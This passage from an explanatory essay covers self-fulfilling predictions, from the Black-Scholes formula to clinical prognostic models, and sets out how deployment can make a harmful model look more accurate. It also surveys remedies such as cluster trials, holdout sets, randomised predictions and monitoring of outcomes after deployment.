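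The skew shows that the formula is not a timeless law of option prices, but it doesn't prove that traders' use of the formula caused the earlier fit. Traders may have started to worry more about crashes. MacKenzie argues that the skew is too large to be only a correction for the formula's mistake about jumps. However, the case has no comparison group, because nobody can observe the Chicago exchange without the formula. Trading costs were also falling for other reasons, such as better technology.

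By Biggs's test, the formula was self-fulfilling only if a different formula would have led to different prices. Healy (2006) points out in *MacKenzie's Engine* that MacKenzie rejects as "crude" the idea that any formula would have come true with enough important backers. A very bad formula would have lost its users money. For example, traders who trusted a formula that valued every option at twice its proper price would have bought options that usually paid out less than they cost. The payout depends on the share's price when the option expires, which the formula does not control. MacKenzie also describes how the mathematician Edward Thorp was using an almost identical formula in 1967 to find overpriced options. Prices might therefore have moved in roughly the same direction without Black and Scholes, only later or less closely.

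### When the formula undermined itself

Using a model can also make its assumptions less true. MacKenzie and Bamford discuss Black-Scholes in *Counterperformativity*, a study of this effect, which resembles a self-defeating prediction. A likely example is portfolio insurance, a strategy based on the same theory, in which investors limited their losses by selling as the market fell. One investor can do this safely, but when many did it in October 1987, their selling probably pushed prices down further, though economists disagree about how much. If so, the theory's users helped cause a crash that was practically impossible under the theory.

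That night, a more familiar kind of self-fulfilling prediction nearly came true. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) describes how banks refused trading firms the credit they needed to survive because they feared the firms would fail, and compares this to Merton's parable of the bank run. By morning, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which traded contracts on share indexes and currencies, was still waiting for $400 million and might have been unable to open. The financial system survived because the exchange's bank guaranteed the money three minutes before trading began, and central bank officials telephoned other bankers to keep them lending despite their fears.

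### Why the effects differ

The people who act on a prediction have far more control over the outcome in some of these cases than in others. A doctor who withdraws life support almost completely determines what happens next. Option traders set the prices that the formula is supposed to predict, and Healy remarks that their exchange, unlike Halley's comet, could not continue without them. A lender who charges more raises only one of a household's costs, and a school counsellor who has a list of names may have no effect on the outcome.

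The self-fulfilling loop is therefore strong for coma patients whose prognosis is uncertain and weak for interest rates. The Wisconsin study was too imprecise to show whether the warnings had any effect. For options, the loop was probably strong for about a decade, but only because the formula was good enough to make its users money.

Feedback about mistakes is late or missing where people need it most. An options trader with a bad formula loses money within months. A school finds out four or five years later whether a pupil graduated, and a doctor who wrongly withdraws treatment never finds out.

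The most reliable studies will tend to cover the mildest uses of predictions. Researchers could assign interest rates at random because the stakes for each borrower were fairly low, and they found a small effect. Where an action could lead to someone's death, researchers had to rely on matching and expert opinion, and the possible effect was much larger. The small effects in the most reliable studies are therefore little reason to expect small effects when a lender refuses someone altogether or a hospital stops treatment.

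## How to tell a sound prediction from a self-fulfilled one

Much of the evidence about the effects of predictions comes from unplanned comparisons, such as the one between Korean and European practice on life support. An organisation can also plan a comparison before it starts using a model. A model can pass the usual check, which is whether it stays accurate after deployment, even if its use is causing deaths.

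### A model that looks better as more patients die

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. The centre has treated all such patients until now, and it uses their records to train a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has taken the treatment away from the patients it was helping.

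Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 patients of each kind and that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 70 | 50 | 80 | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing only (the model's policy) | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Fast-growing only | 70 | 50 | 80 | 0.60 |

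Because the model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of deaths that had the lower one. Before deployment, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow-growing tumours (58.3%) and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast-growing ones (62.5%), so the AUC was 0.60. After deployment, both shares were 70 out of 100, so the AUC was 0.70. The 20 extra deaths were all among patients to whom the model had given a poor prognosis, so they raised its AUC.

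The model's original forecast of 50% survival for fast-growing tumours was correct for patients who had radiotherapy. The centre's mistake was to use a forecast of survival with treatment to decide who should go without it. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* points out that the notion of an accurate prediction becomes ambiguous when predictions affect outcomes. For these patients, the correct forecast is 50% with radiotherapy and 30% without it.

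### What a change in AUC can reveal

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. This measures the model's performance across all its predictions, so it does not identify which ones came true because somebody acted on them.

The proofs cover a simple setting in which a model uses one characteristic with two values, such as slow or fast growth, to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Before deployment, either everyone or nobody gets the treatment. Afterwards, only the group with the higher predicted probability gets it, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment doesn't make the predicted outcome less likely in either group, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. If it makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the AUC must fall. Both results hold regardless of the model's accuracy before deployment.

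In this setting, the change in AUC is enough to work out whether deployment did harm:

| What the model predicts | Who gets treated afterwards | Treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Those likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome, such as survival | Those likely to do well | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
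| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Those at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The table works because deployment changes the treatment of only one group, and the AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move further apart. At the cancer centre, nothing changed for patients with slow-growing tumours, so a wider gap must mean that the other patients are doing worse.

The last row resembles an early warning system such as Wisconsin's, whose AUC should fall if the warnings work. An organisation that dropped the system because it seemed to be getting less accurate would lose a useful tool.

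In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. But their table depends heavily on the earlier policy being uniform, which is rare in practice. If doctors had been treating a random half of each group, and the centre then gave all the treatment to the patients with the better prognosis, both groups' outcomes would change at once. If the treatment helped everyone, the AUC would rise whether total deaths fell or rose. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at models already deployed without a proper evaluation.

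### An alarm that retraining switches off

Calibration reveals the problem better than AUC in the tumour example. The deployed model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% of them now survive, and a routine calibration check would show the gap.

However, the check doesn't show the cause of the discrepancy, since sicker patients or a poorly built model would produce the same one. The standard remedy is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model predicts 70% and 30%, which is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is 0.70. The check no longer finds a discrepancy, and the centre seems to have an even better reason to withhold treatment.

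*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical example. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses ECMO to this patient and others like them, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model in 2025, it predicts a 0% chance for such patients. ECMO may have improved greatly since 2020, but the hospital cannot find out because it no longer offers ECMO to them.

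Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed the outcome rate in either group. Calibration before deployment means that each group's prediction equals its outcome rate under the old policy, and calibration afterwards means that it also equals the rate under the new policy, so the two rates must be equal. Either the group's treatment did not change or the treatment does not affect its outcome rate.

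They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This goes slightly too far, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the cancer centre had stopped treating slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50% and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

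A model that improves outcomes also tends to lose its calibration. Balcarcel and colleagues describe one that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and drugs, the pressure holds, and the model seems to have exaggerated the risk. The researchers suggest recording how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because if they nearly always do, an apparent loss of accuracy may be a sign of success. The direction of the error is also informative. A useful warning should lead to fewer bad outcomes than predicted, while the cancer centre would see more deaths than predicted. Neither pattern is proof, since other things may have changed at the same time.

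### Randomising who can use the model

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose which wards, clinics or hospitals get the model, then compare the patients' outcomes. They randomise groups rather than individual patients because a doctor who has seen the model's scores for some patients may start to treat others differently too.

Such a trial measures the effect of having access to the model, including everything staff do in response. In the tumour example, 50% of patients would die at centres with the model and 40% at centres without it. About 390 patients in each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if patients at the same centre were no more alike than patients at different ones.

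Patients in the same cluster usually have more similar outcomes than patients in different clusters, so a cluster trial needs more patients than one that randomises individuals. If clusters contain m patients each and a share ρ of the variation in outcomes lies between clusters, it needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many. With 60,000 patients in 74 clusters, even a ρ of 0.001 would make the trial only as informative as one that randomised about 33,000 patients individually.

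CONCERN is a warning system for hospital patients who may be about to deteriorate. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, it calculates an hourly risk score partly from how often and when nurses assess a patient, since nurses tend to watch a patient more closely when something worries them. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in a trial, 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the system, compared with 0.95% on the other units, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

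The output of Epic's first sepsis model seemed to reflect what doctors already suspected, whereas CONCERN is designed to share nurses' worries with the rest of the team. Nobody could tell these two uses of clinical suspicion apart from an AUC, but a trial could measure whether the system helped.

Other trials have found that accurate warnings made no difference. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), 10.4% of patients who triggered an alert died, compared with 1.2% of those who did not. But telling a nurse about the alert did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care.

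Balcarcel and colleagues object that trials can be expensive, hard to organise or unethical, and may take so long that the model is out of date when the results arrive. The ethical objection is weakest for a new model, because nobody yet knows whether patients are better off with it. It is much stronger once there is good evidence that a model helps patients, as there now is for CONCERN. A trial also provides little evidence about how the model would work in hospitals whose staff respond differently.

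### Keeping some people outside the model's influence

A model may stay in use for years after a trial ends and need regular updates. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that organisations always keep a random group of people for whom nobody uses the score. The next version of the model is then trained only on their data.

Their example of what goes wrong otherwise is QRISK3, a British score for the risk of heart attack and stroke. A high score may prompt a doctor to prescribe drugs for high blood pressure, which lower the patient's risk. A new model trained on these patients would underestimate the danger of high blood pressure. Retraining can even produce a forecast that is accurate but unhelpful. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score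 could settle at 30%, because doctors would then give partial treatment that leaves the true risk at 30%.

A held-out group, whose doctors don't see the score, shows what happens under ordinary care. Patients whose doctors saw the score but chose not to treat them can't replace this group, because the doctors probably had reasons not to treat them.

The people held out lose whatever benefit the score provides, so the group should be no larger than necessary. Suppose N people will pass through the system before the next update, and n of them are held out. If the extra harm from an imperfectly trained score shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total expected harm is

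n × k + (N − n) × (c + a/n)

Here k is the expected harm to each person without the score, c is the harm with a perfectly trained score, and a/n is the addition from having only n people to learn from. The total is lowest when

n = √(aN / (k − c))

Quadrupling the population therefore only doubles the number held out, and in a large population the share becomes very small.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied a more flexible version of this calculation to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, the best number to hold out was about 10,300, or 2.6%. This was an illustration using partly synthetic data, and no hospital held anyone out. The paper's two estimates of the risk without the score imply either 16 or 32 extra cases among the women held out. The expected total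 was about 8,200 cases.

They argue that holding people out may be the more ethical choice, because every alternative they consider gives the whole population a less accurate score. In a simulation, the harm from retraining on everyone rose steeply over time, while the harm with a held-out group stayed low. This is a good argument about total harm, but it doesn't settle who should bear that harm. The women held out would accept a small extra risk mainly for the benefit of later patients, and medical trials normally require consent for that.

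If a model does more harm than good, the people held out from it are better off. But a held-out group would not by itself have corrected the cancer centre's policy. The forecast for treated patients with fast-growing tumours would have stayed at 50%, and a centre that still reserved treatment for patients with the best prognosis would have kept refusing to treat patients with such tumours. To discover the harm, someone would have had to compare survival in the held-out group with survival among similar patients outside it.

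Hospitals can also calculate the held-out group's scores without showing them to anyone. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* did this at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, where a computer either sent alerts about patients to an emergency team or kept them hidden. Hidden scores let hospitals measure accuracy when nobody has acted on the predictions, and comparing the two groups shows the effect of acting on them. Among the 571 patients, 17.8% of those whose alerts reached the team went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of the others. With so few patients, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of several percentage points.

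### Drawing lots

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning the predictions themselves at random and testing whether people with different predictions have different outcomes. This is how Rosenthal and Jacobson planted predictions at Oak School, but here the purpose is to find out whether predictions affect outcomes in a particular setting before anyone trains a model for it. If s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them, the number of people needed in each group is about

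3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where 3.84 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level. For survival rates of 50% and 30%, as with the fast-growing tumours, the formula gives 46 people per group. For default rates of 19% and 16.5%, which are close to those for the highest and lowest interest rates in the Mexican credit-card trial, it gives about 1,800. These numbers are on the low side. They make the average result just reach significance, so a test of that size would miss a real effect about half the time. Doubling them raises the chance of detection to about 80%.

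Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items on its pages at random. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the men's section, the test detected an effect of position in only 52% of samples of 100,000, because the effect was tiny and clicks were rare. A position on a page is also a loose substitute for a prediction about a person. The test compares averages, so it could miss a prediction that helps some people as much as it harms others.

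Giving doctors a random prognosis for a patient in a coma would be unethical. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that if a model's effects are subtle and random assignment is too costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy the model unless some other method can detect those effects.

A milder option is to draw lots only among people whose scores are close to the threshold. The organisation has little reason to treat them differently from one another, so it gives up little by choosing at random. The lottery measures the effect of the decision only for people near the threshold.

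In Wisconsin's dropout warning system, the estimated effect of a red label had a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points. Assigning the labels at random among the same 1,888 pupils would have reduced the margin to about four points, small enough to distinguish an effect of 4.8 points from zero.

Lotteries held only at the threshold still seem to be rare, but organisations sometimes randomise the decisions that usually follow from a score, as the Mexican bank and the South African lender did with interest rates.

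### Predicting what each action would do

The cancer centre's model gave one predicted chance of survival per patient. Balcarcel and colleagues instead recommend "prediction under intervention", which estimates the outcome under each available treatment. For slow-growing tumours, such a model would predict 70% survival with or without radiotherapy, and for fast-growing ones 50% with it and 30% without it. The centre would have seen that it should treat the fast-growing tumours. The predictions would also stay correct after the policy changed, because they do not depend on how many patients get each treatment.

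Balcarcel and colleagues explain that a high risk of death can mean different things for different patients. ECMO may be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, but worthwhile for a stem-cell patient with an equally poor prognosis, and a single risk score cannot distinguish these cases.

PREDICT Breast, a British website for women who have had surgery for early breast cancer, is a well-known example. It estimates a patient's survival after surgery alone and with further treatments such as chemotherapy. Its estimates of how much those treatments help are based largely on randomised trials.

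The main obstacle to building such a model is data. The cancer centre had treated everyone, so its records could not show what happens without radiotherapy. Hospitals that have treated similar patients differently can use methods such as the adjustment formula from the tutoring example, if they assume that their records include every confounder. Randomised trials avoid that assumption, but they are often too small to show how much each kind of patient benefits. Building the model raises few ethical problems if trials already exist. Otherwise, somebody has to randomise the treatment itself, which is much harder to justify than randomising access to a score.

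### When past records are enough

An organisation that has already used a model for years may hope to learn its effects without an experiment. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when this is possible. They want to know the average outcome for people with characteristics x if they received the prediction ŷ:

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

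Training a second model on both the characteristics and the earlier prediction generally does not distinguish a sound prediction from a self-fulfilled one, because most models always give the same prediction to people with the same characteristics. If every patient with a fast-growing tumour got the same low score, there are no records of how such patients fare after a high one.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three exceptions. The simplest is when the old predictions were partly random, for example because an organisation added noise to protect people's privacy. Analysts can then use the records to estimate the effect of any new model whose predictions fall within the range that similar people received.

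Past records can also be enough to isolate a prediction's effect if the old model was more complicated than the process it predicted. Suppose that an outcome depends on a characteristic x and a prediction ŷ according to y = 2x + 0.5ŷ. If the old model's prediction was 4x, the records show y = 4x, and nobody can tell how much of that came from the prediction. But if the prediction was x², the records show y = 2x + 0.5x², and an analyst who knows that the characteristic's own effect is linear can attribute the squared term to the prediction. The analyst has to know this already, because if the characteristic's own effect was slightly curved, the method would attribute that curvature to the prediction too.

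The third exception is a prediction with only a few possible values, such as Wisconsin's coloured labels. Researchers can then compare people on either side of a threshold, as they did in Wisconsin. To estimate effects far from the threshold, they would have to assume that the label changes the outcome by the same amount for everyone.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on census data with simulated effects. When one of the three conditions held, including the old prediction as an input let the second model accurately forecast outcomes under a new prediction. When none held, including it made the forecasts worse. The researchers also assumed that a prediction about one person does not affect anyone else, and that predictions change outcomes but not people's characteristics.

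All three methods require a record of what the model predicted for each person at the time. Organisations often keep only people's characteristics and outcomes, which makes a later investigation much harder. Storing the predictions costs little and raises few ethical problems beyond the usual privacy concerns.

### What developers have to monitor

Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance that medical regulators published between 2021 and 2023. The US Food and Drug Administration called for monitoring after deployment to keep patients safe, but seemed to mean mostly monitoring of predictive performance. The European Medicines Agency's draft paper on AI in the development and use of medicines also recommended planned monitoring, but only of performance. The cancer centre's model would have passed a check of its AUC, failed a check of its calibration, and passed both after retraining.

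They suggest that it may sometimes be right to require developers to monitor changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes as well. At the cancer centre, this would have shown that patients with fast-growing tumours stopped getting radiotherapy and that deaths rose soon afterwards. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, but it would at least have led people to ask whether the change in treatment had caused the extra deaths.

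Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that American rules, which let developers update some models without a new approval each time, could allow bias from retraining to go unnoticed. Balcarcel and colleagues point out a similar gap in TRIPOD+AI, a widely used guideline for reporting studies of prediction models. It does not require researchers to report how a model's predictions, and the treatments that follow, might affect its later performance.

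In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) suggest training models with less statistical weight on outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. They acknowledge that this would leave the models with less to learn from.

The tumour example shows the limits of giving new patients less weight. Suppose the centre retrains its model on 100 old patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 of whom survived, and 100 new ones, 30 of whom survived. With equal weights, the model predicts 40% survival. If the new patients count half as much, it predicts 43%. If they count for nothing, it predicts 50%, but it gains no information about fast-growing tumours after deployment. Lower weights slow the growth of the error, but only new patients whose treatment the model did not influence can supply the missing information. Prince and colleagues suggest using patients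 whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, but doctors may have chosen those patients because they looked more likely to recover.

In *Making a Murderer* (2024), Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that risk assessment tools such as COMPAS may cause some of the crime they predict, and that developers and users should have to investigate these effects. They call for "explainability-in-context", clarifying how a tool causally interacts with the people, technology and institutions around it. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025), Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen extend the responsibility to regulators and policy-makers, and urge researchers on algorithmic fairness to give these effects more attention.

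I think it is right to include the organisations that use a model. A developer can explain how a score should influence decisions, but only the court or hospital knows what its staff did after seeing the score and can hide it from a random group. A contract for a new model could specify who will record the predictions and decisions, and which people or sites will go without the score.
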